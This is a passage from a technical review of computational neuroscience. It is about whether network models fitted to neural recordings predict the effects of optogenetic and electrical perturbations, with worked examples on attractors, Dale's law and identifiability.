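For the feedforward circuit without light, the generic network was slightly closer to the test trials than the constrained one, with a distance of 0.16 against 0.19. With light, the generic network's distance rose to 1.15, and the constrained network's rose only to 0.25. Choosing a network by its fit to trials without light would therefore have favored the generic one, although it was much less accurate on trials with light. The results for the recurrent circuit were similar.

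When the researchers silenced B in the generic networks, every trial became a hit, although the true hit rate hardly changed. On average across both circuits and both kinds of light, the generic networks mispredicted the change in hit rate by 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

An error of 7 points is more than twice the 3-point effect of silencing B in the recurrent circuit. Predicting that light on B never changes the hit rate would be exactly right for the feedforward circuit and 3 points off for silencing in the recurrent one. So the hit rates are good evidence that the constraints prevent large false effects, but weak evidence that the constrained networks can predict small real ones.

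These results are also weak evidence that fitting recovers the wiring. The clearest sign of feedback was an early rise in A's activity when light activated B, which should occur only in the recurrent circuit. Reproducing this difference required Dale's law and local inhibition. Spikes and the penalty on long connections also seemed to help. Sourmpis and colleagues call this result subtle and expect it to be less reproducible than the main one.

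### Why signs and short-range inhibition matter

They removed one feature at a time and repeated the whole procedure to find out which features were responsible. The table gives the single-trial distance for each variant, where lower is better.

| Network | Feedforward, no light | Feedforward, light | Recurrent, no light | Recurrent, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained (all features) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
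| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| With long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without the penalty on long connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without the single-trial error in training | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |

The constraints that made the most consistent difference were Dale's law and local inhibition. Sourmpis and colleagues explain that with both constraints, a stimulated unit's direct effect on its targets always has the right sign and reaches the right area, whereas without them the effect is often wrong.

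Ordinary trials cannot correct such mistakes. Suppose, for example, that an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit in B always rise together, both reaching an activity of 1 on a hit. The input to A is then the sum of their two connection strengths, and the recordings determine only this sum. If light raises the inhibitory unit to 3, this silences the excitatory unit.

| Strength from excitatory unit | Strength from inhibitory unit | Input to A on a hit | Input to A with B silenced |
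|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −6 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

All three rows fit the undisturbed data perfectly. In the last row, silencing B drives A strongly, much as in the generic networks. Dale's law rules out that row but allows the middle one, in which silencing B wrongly suppresses A. Sourmpis and colleagues saw this suppression in the variant with long-range inhibition. If inhibition must also be local, only the first row remains.

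Dale's law also matters within area B, because without it a unit that represents an inhibitory neuron may excite its neighbours, and a current meant to silence the area can activate it instead.

The penalty on long connections had mixed effects. Removing it produced a large average error for the feedforward circuit, which has no feedback, and a slightly smaller one for the recurrent circuit. The feedforward error varied widely between networks (1.37 ± 1.42), and Sourmpis and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the penalty.

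Spikes made no significant difference to the predictions overall (p = 0.31). The variant without them did better on one circuit and worse on the other. A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that the first version of the paper claimed an advantage for spiking that no figure supported. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that spiking had not significantly improved the predictions and rewrote the passages. They suspect that spikes would matter more for perturbations with precise timing, because the light they simulated affects many cells for tens of milliseconds.

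These results favour constraints that describe how the perturbation enters the circuit. Optogenetics selects cells by type, so a model of its effects needs the right signs and targets for each cell type. Other constraints might matter more for other perturbations. If a drug slowed every cell equally, for example, the model's time constants would matter more and the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory cells would matter less.

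### Silencing six areas of mouse cortex

For a test in living animals, Sourmpis and colleagues used published data from thirsty mice that had learned to detect when a whisker moved. On half the trials the whisker moved, and one second later a sound told the mouse it could lick for water. On the other trials the whisker stayed still, and licking after the sound led to a time-out. The experimenters had recorded 6,182 neurons in 12 brain areas across 18 mice.

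The fitted networks cover the six areas most relevant to the task: the primary and secondary whisker sensory areas (wS1 and wS2), the primary and secondary whisker motor areas (wM1 and wM2), the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), and the primary motor area for the tongue and jaw (tjM1). Each area has 200 excitatory and 50 inhibitory units, or 1,500 in total across the six areas. Nobody recorded all the corresponding neurons together, so the researchers combined neurons from different sessions and compared single trials session by session. A weighted sum of the excitatory units' activity produces a simulated jaw movement. A separate classifier is then used to determine whether the model has licked. It identified real licks from jaw movements with 94% accuracy.

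The generic network again fitted ordinary test trials better, with a distance of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the constrained network. The researchers then silenced one area at a time in each network during the whisker stimulus, the delay or the response, and compared the resulting change in licking with the change in the mice. The constrained network's average error was 16 percentage points, significantly lower than the generic network's 21 (p = 0.014). Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement.

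The constraints therefore removed about a quarter of the error in mice, compared with six-sevenths in the artificial circuits. A smaller reduction in mice is to be expected, because the cortex receives signals from many regions that the model omits, whereas the artificial circuits contained only the simulated neurons in the data. Whether an error of 16 points is small depends on how much the light changed licking. The natural baseline is the average size of the real change, which equals the error from predicting that silencing has no effect.

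The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing wS1, ALM and tjM1. This fits a chain in which the whisker signal passes from wS1 to ALM and then to tjM1, which moves the tongue and jaw. But the network underestimated the effects of silencing wS2, wM1 and wM2, possibly because several areas carry similar signals, so the fitted network can route a signal around an area the animal depends on. If so, the accurate predictions show that wS1, ALM and tjM1 matter at certain times, but the route between them remains uncertain.

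The strength of the simulated light is also a free choice. In the mouse test, the researchers chose the strength that best reproduced the recorded licking. They did not train any connections on perturbed trials, but this choice did use the perturbed behaviour, so the test is slightly easier than a prediction made with no knowledge of the outcome. If they tuned the strength for the constrained network and then applied it to the generic one, it may also have favoured the constrained network. Some such choice is hard to avoid because, as García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, recordings without an input contain no information about how strongly that input would drive the system.

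The most important limitation is that the experimenters recorded only behaviour during the optogenetic sessions used in the study. A reviewer asked for measures such as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and Sourmpis and colleagues replied that recording and stimulation took place in separate sessions. A network can therefore predict a missed lick correctly for the wrong reason, for example if silencing wS1 lowers activity everywhere in the model but only in ALM in the mouse.

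Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025), in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*, compared a model's predictions with neural activity recorded during optogenetic silencing. They fitted a model of five brain regions to undisturbed trials from mice that licked left or right after a high or low tone. In other trials, light silenced ALM while electrodes recorded from all the regions. They simulated this by setting every signal that the model sends out of ALM to zero. The model correctly predicted that activity would change most in the parts of the thalamus with strong connections to and from ALM, less in the superior colliculus and other parts of the thalamus, and least in the midbrain reticular nucleus. Anatomy alone might have suggested which region would change most, so the rest of the order is more informative. Liu and colleagues also warn that if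 an unrecorded region drives several recorded ones, passive recordings cannot show that the apparent communication between them is spurious.

### Should the training data include perturbed trials?

Another reviewer pointed out that a model might predict new perturbations better if its training data included some perturbed trials, which could make the constraints less necessary. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably help. They didn't do it because there were too few trials with light for each area to both train and test the networks, and because training on them would have undermined the claim that the constraints themselves improve predictions of new perturbations. They added that even a model trained on all available data needs to be tested on some perturbations left out of training.

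Recent work on electrical stimulation supports the reviewer's suggestion. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) fitted models to recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex and from electrodes in human brains, including periods of stimulation. The models predicted responses to stimulation that were not in the training data, and in the human data they generalised to some extent to a site left out of training. This approach must be fitted to stimulation data, whereas the wiring constraints come from general anatomy and require no extra trials, but a researcher could use both.

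The same reviewer asked how many networks were compared, and the answer was three to six for each variant, with different random starting connections and noise. That is a small sample for the more variable results. For the feedforward circuit under light, the 95% interval for the generic network's distance runs from 0.08 to 2.22, which includes the constrained network's 0.25. The evidence for the reversal is much stronger when the results for both circuits are combined (p = 0.0003). The eLife assessment of Sourmpis and colleagues calls the evidence "compelling", which is more accurate for the artificial circuits than for the mice.

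### Choosing cells by their gradient

If a fitted network responds to light as the brain does, a researcher can also use it to choose which cells to stimulate. Let $Y$ be the total jaw movement on a trial, and let $u_i^t$ be the input to unit $i$ at time $t$. For small changes in input,

$$\Delta Y = \sum_{i,t} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial u_i^t}\, \Delta u_i^t + \epsilon$$

where the remainder $\epsilon$ is negligible if the changes are small enough. Each derivative, or gradient, is the amount by which $Y$ changes for each unit of extra input to one cell at one moment. The calculation that trains a network can also supply all these gradients in a single backward pass through the trial. In an animal, an experimenter would have to stimulate each cell separately and average over dozens of trials. At 30 trials each, 1,500 cells would need 45,000 trials for a single time window.

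Sourmpis and colleagues checked the formula on networks fitted to the mouse data. In each 100-millisecond window, they chose the 20 units with the highest or lowest gradients and reran the trial with the same noise, adding a small current to those units. Stimulating units with strongly positive gradients increased the jaw movement, and stimulating those with negative gradients reduced it. The method also worked in spiking networks, where the gradients depend on the artificial slope.

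They then simulated a closed-loop experiment, in which the stimulation depends on current activity. One fitted network stood in for the mouse. The program recorded this network's spikes until 100 milliseconds before the decision period, then searched a bank of simulated trials for the closest match. It looked up the gradients for that trial and immediately stimulated the units with the highest values. This consistently increased jaw movement, while stimulating the units with the lowest gradients decreased it. As a control, they stimulated the 40 units with gradients closest to zero.

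Nobody has yet tried this in an animal. The simulated "mouse" was a network of the same kind as the model, so the demonstration shows that the procedure works if the model is right, but not whether the gradients of a network fitted to cortex match those of the cortex. A model whose predictions of licking are off by 16 points on average may well rank individual cells wrongly, because the average effect of silencing 250 cells is weak evidence about the effect of each one.

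One reviewer also asked why experimenters should care about such small perturbations. In response to the original reviews, Sourmpis and colleagues expanded their argument that precisely targeted stimulation could help dissect small circuits. Gradients would let experimenters select cells by their predicted effect on behaviour, not just by genetic type.

Even in a perfect model, gradients can miss the effect of a large perturbation. In the four-unit memory, a small disturbance of the latent variable $\kappa$ shrinks to less than 2% of its initial size within five time constants. The gradient of the stored value with respect to an earlier input is therefore close to zero for every unit, including the two that hold the memory, but a large enough pulse to those two units switches the bit. For decisions with attractors, a researcher needs to simulate the intended pulse at full strength rather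 than rely on the gradient alone.

### A simulated zebrafish with a known circuit

In mice, nobody can check the fitted connections against the true ones. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) made this check possible with a simulation of a larval zebrafish, which turns and swims in response to moving stripes. Its visual circuit has 36 units in three stages. Eight in the early pretectum receive signals from the eyes, 24 in the late pretectum combine them, and four command units control swimming and turning.

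A language model wrote programs to predict the activity of all 36 units for 256 milliseconds, given their previous activity, the visual signals and whether the fish was swimming. A search procedure repeatedly selected promising programs for the language model to modify. The researchers fitted and tested the programs on three patterns of motion and kept a fourth to test how well they generalised. They ran one search without restrictions. In another, they told the language model which connections exist between the stages, but not how strong those connections are or whether they are excitatory or inhibitory.

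The best program from each search had the following errors. The first, second and fourth rows are average absolute errors in activity, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Unrestricted search | Search with wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| New trials with familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Unfamiliar motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

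Both programs were almost perfect on familiar patterns, but on the unfamiliar pattern the unrestricted program was wrong by an average of 14% of the full range. To compare connections, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each unit's activity would alter every other unit one step later. The unrestricted program had largely missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum and relied instead on connections within the late pretectum that do not exist in the simulated fish.

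The timescales explain this mistake. At rest, the early pretectum moves only 1% of the way towards its new value in each millisecond, and the late pretectum follows it without delay. A late unit's previous activity therefore predicts its next value very well without influencing it. Lueckmann and colleagues exposed the error with a perturbation test in which they set one unit, or all 36, to the maximum and let the activity decay. The unrestricted program produced oscillations that the real circuit never shows, while the program with wiring information closely followed the true decay.

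Comparing only the best program from each search exaggerates how badly unrestricted search generalises. Among the 50 best programs from each search, the median error on unfamiliar motion was 0.0083 without wiring information and 0.0003 with it, a ratio of about 28, compared with more than 500 for the single best programs. But the median connection error was 7.58 without wiring information and 0.34 with it, and half of the unrestricted programs had errors between 7.55 and 7.73. Some programs therefore generalised fairly well to new motion but still had the wrong mechanism, so testing a model on an unfamiliar stimulus cannot fully replace perturbing it.

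The prompt also gave the search a lot of wiring information. It stated that late pretectal units depend only on the early ones and not on their own past, which directly ruled out the mistake that the unrestricted programs made. The search itself found the pattern of excitation and inhibition, which matched the true one in sign and relative strength. Sourmpis and colleagues did the opposite, fixing the signs of the connections and letting training determine which excitatory ones were needed. Each kind of knowledge helped in its setting. However, the fish simulation had complete recordings and an exact wiring diagram, and Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy or partial recordings to future work.

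The fish simulation also shows that a prediction benchmark can rank the true circuit below a model with no mechanism if the benchmark omits the circuit's inputs. When the researchers gave the true circuit the past activity but no visual signals, its predictions were less accurate than assuming that activity would stay the same. Without visual input, the circuit's activity decays to rest, whereas moving stripes keep it going in the fish.

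### Constraining the model or choosing the perturbation

Wiring constraints are meant to make a model reliable for any perturbation the experimenter can deliver. Zhang and a co-author instead looked for perturbations whose effects the recordings already determine, and found that pulses aligned with the low-rank structure their artificial network shared with its "twins" meet this condition. They conclude that low-dimensional activity determines this latent structure but not most of the individual connections.

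Which approach to use depends on the available tools. Light that drives every inhibitory cell in an area has no particular alignment with the latent structure, so predicting its effects requires the right cell types and targets. An experimenter who can aim at individual cells could use the patterns on which fitted networks agree. But the twins had a unit for every unit of the original, whereas a model of cortex covers a tiny fraction of the cells. The agreement between twins has also not yet been tested against a living circuit.

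Two networks that fit the same recordings may have different connections, so their gradients may identify different cells to stimulate. Before stimulating an animal, a researcher could calculate the gradients in several fitted networks and choose only cells that rank highly in all of them. If the rankings differed, the data would not determine which cells matter. Matching rankings would be less conclusive, because networks trained with the same constraints can share the same mistake.

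## Do living neural populations recover from perturbation as models predict?

Researchers who record neurons while stimulating them can test a model more strictly than Sourmpis and colleagues could with the mice's behaviour alone. A model of a circuit's dynamics predicts the path that activity should follow in the milliseconds or seconds after stimulation, and researchers can compare this prediction with the recorded activity.

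### What should remain of a push

Near a steady state, and leaving aside any rotation, a small displacement of activity evolves as

$$\delta(t) = \sum_k c_k\, e^{-t/\tau_k}\, v_k$$

Here each $v_k$ is a direction of activity, $c_k$ is the part of the push that lies along it, and $\tau_k$ is that part's time constant. The models neuroscientists usually compare differ mainly in how many of these time constants are long.

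| Model | After a small push | After a large push |
|---|---|---|
| One attractor | Activity returns to the same state | The same |
| Two attractors | Activity returns to the state it left | Activity may settle in the other state |
| Line attractor | Activity returns to the line but stays displaced along it | The same, until activity reaches the end of the line |
| Low-dimensional dynamics | The push persists in a few directions and fades in the rest | The same |
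| Path set by outside inputs | Activity returns quickly to the path from every direction | The same |

The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares a continuous attractor, such as a line, to flat ground, where a ball stays where you put it. Two discrete attractors are like two valleys. After a small nudge, a ball in either valley rolls back, as it would if there were only one, so small pushes cannot show how many attractors there are.

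Averaging over trials can make two point attractors look like a line attractor. Suppose the two attractors lie at 1 and −1, and a strong push switches activity from 1 to −1 on 20% of trials. The average then settles at 0.6, as it would if activity had stayed partly displaced on every trial. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at single trials, where activity switching between two point attractors never rests near 0.6.

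A biological line attractor is also never perfect. If activity slides back along the line with a time constant of 100 seconds, the circuit looks like a line attractor in a ten-second recording and like a single point attractor in a ten-minute recording.

### Two end points in mouse frontal cortex

While a mouse waits to lick left or right, neurons in ALM, one of the frontal areas in the whisker-task networks, keep firing in a pattern that depends on the coming lick. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) investigated what sustains this pattern. It probably depends on interactions among cells, rather than on each cell alone changing how it converts input into output. According to the Simons Foundation, recordings of the voltage inside single cells, combined with injections of current, gave no sign of such a change. The cells' internal dynamics did not slow down during the delay, and the number of spike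 bursts stayed the same.

Inagaki and colleagues then used light to briefly displace the population's activity. Activity usually moved back to the end point for the planned lick. Occasionally it moved to the other end point, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

The recovery is evidence against a continuous attractor, and the switches are evidence against a single attractor. But the experiment does not show that ALM creates the two end points by itself. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, interprets the result as an externally driven discrete attractor, in which input from outside ALM helps set the states that activity approaches.

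Any model with two attractors predicts that perturbed activity will either return or switch, and such models are older than this experiment. But the prediction did not specify how quickly activity should return or how strong a push should be needed to switch it.

### Small groups with a memory of their own

Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann (2021), in *Targeted photostimulation uncovers circuit motifs supporting short-term memory*, used much smaller perturbations in the motor cortex of mice performing a similar memory task. They used two-photon photostimulation, which focuses a laser so that only cells at chosen points absorb enough light to respond. They measured how the other cells reacted with a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active.

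The researchers stimulated groups of fewer than ten neurons with light. A sparse set of other neurons, spread over about 100 micrometres, also responded, and neurons with similar preferences in the task were more likely to be coupled. Both the stimulated and the coupled neurons kept responding for seconds after the light went off. The stimulation also biased the mouse's answer seconds later, in a direction predictable from the stimulated neurons' preferences.

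These results rule out a single attractor to which activity rapidly returns. They are also hard to reconcile with one latent variable shared by the whole area. In a rank-one network, every unit receives the same signal, so perturbing different groups should affect the same cells. Daie and colleagues instead found that perturbing different groups affected different sets of coupled neurons. They suggest that the area contains many intermixed modules, each able to maintain its own activity.

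It is not clear how this fits with the two end points that Inagaki and colleagues found. Suppose the area held ten independent modules, each with two stable states, +1 and −1. If all ten started at +1, reversing one would lower the average from 1 to 0.8, and it would stay there, because the average could rest at eleven levels instead of two. For both results to hold, the modules would have to be coupled loosely enough for one to differ from the rest for a few seconds, but tightly enough for the whole population to settle at one end point after a large disturbance. Persistence for a few seconds also does not show whether a module has two stable states, a short line attractor or just a slow decay.

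The researchers based their prediction about behaviour on the cells' tuning, not on a fitted model of the dynamics. The modules are an explanation of the results, so they still need a separate test.

### Light and electric current in monkey motor cortex

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) compared three accounts of motor cortex during reaching. If the cortex is a reservoir network, it can produce activity in many dimensions even though a simple task uses only a few, and almost any perturbation should cause a complicated, lasting response. If it has low-dimensional dynamics, as a low-rank network does, only perturbations in a few directions should have lasting effects. If inputs from elsewhere drive its activity along a fixed path, the effects of every perturbation should fade quickly.

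They used a virus to make excitatory neurons light-sensitive in the premotor and primary motor cortex of two monkeys. On randomly chosen trials, they switched on a light for 200 milliseconds at one of several moments before or during a reach. They recorded 916 neurons around four stimulation sites.

The light displaced the population's activity by more than the distance between any two states on ordinary trials. The reaches did not change, except that the monkeys started them slightly later when light hit premotor cortex at the go signal. The displacement was the same for every reach direction and faded rapidly once the light went off. This is strong evidence against a reservoir network, because random pushes to the excitatory cells in a simulated network of that kind had long-lasting effects.

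The rapid fading also contradicted a simple version of the low-dimensional account. A linear model that O'Shea and colleagues fitted to ordinary trials predicted that the displacement would fade slowly. Much of the displacement lay in the dimensions where activity normally varies most, and in the model, activity along those dimensions changed slowly. Adding stimulated trials to the fit corrected the prediction, but the corrected model failed again when the researchers shuffled how strongly the light drove each neuron.

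They then built a linear network of 1,500 to 2,500 units that obeyed Dale's law and balanced excitation against inhibition. They chose a random set of directions in its activity, one for every hundred units, and required activity in those directions to evolve without influence from the rest of the network's activity. They fitted the network only to ordinary trials. Random positive inputs to its excitatory units then caused a large displacement in activity that faded quickly, as in the monkeys.

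Two variables are enough to show why. Let $e$ and $i$ be the activity of the excitatory and inhibitory units relative to their usual levels:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e \\ i \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e \\ i \end{pmatrix}_{t}$$

A push of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(3, 3)$ after one step and $(0, 0)$ after two, because the excitatory units drive both groups and then excitation and inhibition cancel. Ordinary noise is amplified in the same way, so the direction of greatest variance is $(1, 1)$, although activity along it does not persist. In the full network, the rest of the push is random. With $K$ lasting directions among $N$ units, about $\sqrt{K/N}$ of a random push falls within them, which is 10% here.

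The match with the recordings is less demanding than it may seem. The researchers used stimulated trials to fit a weighted sum of network units to each recorded neuron, then tested the fit on a stimulation time they had left out. But the light had the same effect at every stimulation time, so the weights would be expected to carry over. The displacement also faded at the right speed, which is stronger evidence because the researchers did not adjust the network's dynamics to achieve this.

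Rapid fading would also be expected if neural activity followed an externally imposed path. To distinguish that account from low-dimensional dynamics, O'Shea and colleagues needed to displace activity along directions in which the displacement would last, so they applied electric current to the motor cortex of two other monkeys over 21 sessions. In some sessions the current deflected the hand in mid-reach. It also made the activity patterns for different reaches more similar, and this contraction persisted for hundreds of milliseconds. In primary motor cortex, the degree of contraction accounted for 63% of the variation between sessions in how much the hand's movement changed. The overall size of the displacement in neural activity did not predict that change.

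At the end of stimulation, the researchers measured the part of the activity that the common displacement could not explain, then used the network to predict how it would evolve over the next 200 milliseconds. In most sessions the predictions correlated strongly with the recordings. They were also better than predictions from a scrambled network with the same time constants.

The lasting effects are evidence against the idea that external inputs drive activity along a fixed path, but only if the current did not change those inputs. It may have changed them, because current excites axons, including some that connect the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A change in inputs would explain the lasting effects more easily than it would explain why activity then evolved as predicted from the ordinary dynamics. O'Shea and colleagues accept that these dynamics probably involve the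 thalamus as well as the cortex.

Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combine artificial connections with recorded firing rates. They conclude that external signals, not internal processing, cause the changes of state during a reach. Their evidence is that the networks reproduce recorded activity, which is weaker support than correctly predicting the effect of a perturbation.

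The low-dimensional network did not strictly predict the results either, because the researchers probably designed it knowing what it had to explain. A conference abstract from March 2022, *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states*, already reports the effects of light and current but does not mention the network, which appears in the December preprint. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* made its prediction before there were any data from monkeys. Its model of cortex and thalamus implies that after activity is briefly silenced during preparation, it should recover selectively, in the directions that would otherwise cause movement errors. The light experiments are a poor test of this because the light barely disturbed those directions.

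The abstract also proposed that light could alter movements if experimenters aimed it at the directions that matter. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) have since reported a consistent result in *Targeted stimulation of motor cortex neural ensembles drives learned movements*. In mice that had learned to press a lever, they briefly stimulated about 20 motor-cortex neurons that normally become active before the movement. This produced movements like the learned one, along with a sequence of activity in unstimulated neurons that resembled the usual sequence. The flash had no temporal pattern, so the motor cortex cannot have been copying one from it. They chose the cells by their timing rather than with a fitted model, so the experiment supports the proposal but does not test a predicted time course.

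### Adding up pulses in the hypothalamus

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, fitted their model before stimulating neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps control aggression. In earlier recordings from fighting male mice, activity there had risen and persisted as if along a line. Mice can't fight with their heads fixed, as the microscope for precise stimulation requires, so the researchers used mice that watched another mouse attack an intruder. Watching activates many of the same neurons as fighting.

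They fitted a model to data from nine mice that were watching other mice. The model divides the possible states into regions, each with its own linear rule, and it contained a slow dimension and a fast one. They then removed the other mice and chose the five neurons that contributed most strongly to one of the dimensions and responded reliably to light. They stimulated these neurons together in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

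If a pulse adds 1 to a dimension that decays with time constant $\tau$, the peak after each pulse follows from the one before:

$$p_{n+1} = 1 + e^{-20/\tau}\, p_n$$

| Time constant | First peak | Second peak | Third peak | Fourth peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50 seconds | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 2.42 |
| 200 seconds | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.72 | 3.46 |

The slow dimension had time constants of about 50 to 200 seconds, so the effects of repeated pulses to its neurons should add up. They did in eight mice, and activity did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. In seven mice, pulses to the neurons of the fast dimension left no lasting trace. Vinograd and colleagues also moved activity along the slow dimension and then pushed it along the fast one. Activity returned to its new position rather than to the original baseline, as a line attractor requires.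 Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both dimensions did not move activity along either one.

The growth stopped after the third pulse, although based on the table, a fourth should still have added 14% to 27%. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that activity had reached the end of the line attractor. The stimulated cells may also have responded less strongly to repeated light.

The experiment rules out a quick return to one state. It also makes it unlikely that the hypothalamus was following a slow signal from another area, because the other mice had gone and the light alone produced the persistent activity. But after only three steps, a row of closely spaced stable states would look much the same as a continuous line. The stimulation did not visibly change the mice's behaviour, so the evidence linking this activity to aggression is still correlational or comes from other experiments.

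The response is also weak evidence about what holds the activity in place. Across eight mice, activity decayed more slowly in those with stronger coupling among the slow neurons ($r^2 = 0.87$), but coupling was unrelated to how quickly activity had climbed while the mice watched ($r^2 = 0.01$), so outside input may drive the climb. Simulated networks with fast synapses could not reproduce both the observed density of coupling and the slow decay. Networks with signals lasting about 20 seconds could, which suggests that slow chemical messengers are involved.

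Results from other species and brain areas also call for caution about mechanism. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, point out that the zebrafish circuit that holds the eyes in position has many available line-attractor models, which differ in their balance of excitation and inhibition. *Inhibitory-modulatory coupling generates persistent activity during working memory* (2026) attributes persistent activity in fruit flies to neurons that inhibit, rather than excite, one another. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* also found support for a line attractor after brief light pulses in the mouse habenula, an area that tracks reward, but its 1,078 neurons came from only two mice.

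### How real light differs from simulated light

Experimenters rarely know how many neurons they have stimulated. In the monkeys, firing rates rose as far as 2 millimetres from the fibre, probably in cells that the light drove directly and in others that those cells excited. Cortex has tens of thousands of neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface, so hundreds of thousands may have been within range. O'Shea and colleagues therefore simulated 100 random patterns of stimulation in each of 20 networks. The rapid fading did not depend on the pattern, so they could test it without knowing which cells the light had reached. Testing a prediction about one particular group of cells would need much more precise light.

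Even focused light can reach neighbouring cells, so Vinograd and colleagues repeated their analysis without the targeted neurons or any neuron within 50 micrometres of them. The remaining slow neurons still added up the pulses.

The targeted cells may also respond in the wrong direction, so it is unsafe to assume that light excites or inhibits them as intended. In the simulations of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, strong input to 60% of the inhibitory neurons made some of them fire faster and many fire more slowly, while all the excitatory neurons fired more slowly. Many inhibitory neurons slowed because they suppress the excitatory neurons that normally drive them, and so lost more input than the stimulation supplied. Watkins de Jong and colleagues (2023) also found unexpected and paradoxical responses in real hippocampal tissue when they used light to excite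 or inhibit neurons.

When silencing ends, neurons can rebound and fire faster than before. Many cells have a slow current that restrains them after they have been active, and it decays while they are silent. For example, let a cell's firing rate be $10 - a$, where the restraint $a$ slowly approaches the firing rate. The cell normally settles at 5, with $a$ also at 5. If light silences it for one time constant of the restraint, $a$ falls to 1.8, and when the light goes off the cell fires at 8.2 before slowly returning to 5. A simulation without this current would start the recovery from silence instead of from a burst. Ramping the light down reduces the rebound but makes it less clear when the recovery begins.

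Unrecorded areas make it hard to determine where a memory is held. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetics in mice, describes an experiment in which silencing the thalamus during a delay almost abolished firing in ALM, and silencing ALM strongly reduced firing in the thalamus. Two areas, A and B, that do nothing except excite each other illustrate the problem:

$$\tau \frac{dA}{dt} = -A + B, \qquad \tau \frac{dB}{dt} = -B + A$$

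Neither area A nor area B can hold a value alone. But if a flash raises A from 0 to 1, A falls to 0.5 and stays there, because B rises to 0.5 and supports it. Someone who recorded only from A would see part of the increase fade and the rest persist, and in a network fitted to those recordings, A would hold the whole memory.

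## Which perturbations can tell rival mechanisms apart?

Identifiability determines whether recordings can rule out a wrong model, such as one that places a memory shared by two areas in only one of them. A model is identifiable from a given kind of data if only one version of it fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling its variables. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that models learned from many indirect measurements generally aren't identifiable. Many incompatible mechanisms imply essentially the same relationships wherever there are data, so neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is enough to establish the mechanism. Interventions can supply the missing evidence, but some distinguish rival mechanisms far better than others.

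### Gains and states that a passive recording misses

A system with one variable is enough to show the problem:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + b\,u$$

Here $x$ is the activity, $u$ is an input that the experimenter controls, and the input gain $b$ sets how strongly $u$ drives $x$. Without input, the system has attractors at −1 and 1 and an unstable state at 0. Because $b$ only multiplies $u$, it has no effect when $u = 0$. Two circuits that differ only in gain then behave identically, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart from recordings made without input, however long those recordings are.

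Suppose the system rests in the left well, at −1. Between −1 and 0, the term $x - x^3$ is negative and pushes the activity back toward −1. The push is strongest at $x = -0.58$, where the term equals $-2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about −0.385. A sustained input therefore moves the system into the right well only if $bu$ exceeds 0.385. The table shows where the activity settles while the input lasts.

| Sustained input $u$ | Settles at, if $b = 1$ | Settles at, if $b = 0.5$ | Difference |
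|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | −0.84 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 0.13 |

An input of 0.5 separates the two gains because, after it ends, the first circuit stays in the right well and the second returns to the left one. The input has to last about 5 units of time because the activity moves slowly past the narrowest point. After a shorter input, both circuits return to −1. An input of 1 pushes both circuits into the right well, so it doesn't separate the gains. An input of 0.1 can in principle reveal the gain, but if single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.075, the experimenter needs about 75 trials to keep the risk of mistaking either gain for the other at 5%.

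The experimenter also has to know the input $u$. A gain of 1 with an input of 0.5 gives the same activity as a gain of 0.5 with an input of 1, so an experimenter who is unsure how much light reached the cells can estimate only the product of gain and input.

Passive recordings also contain little information about states that the circuit rarely visits. García Alanis and colleagues simulated systems of this kind with noise of strength 0.14. At that strength, the activity in the left well varies around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. By the standard formula for escape from a well, it would cross to the other side on its own about once every 500 billion units of time. A linear model, $dx/dt = -2(x+1) + bu$, fits such a recording almost as well as the true equation but has only one attractor. Even with the correct gain, $b = 1$, it predicts that an input of 0.5 will shift the activity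 to −0.75 and no further.

### How unrecorded neurons create false attractors

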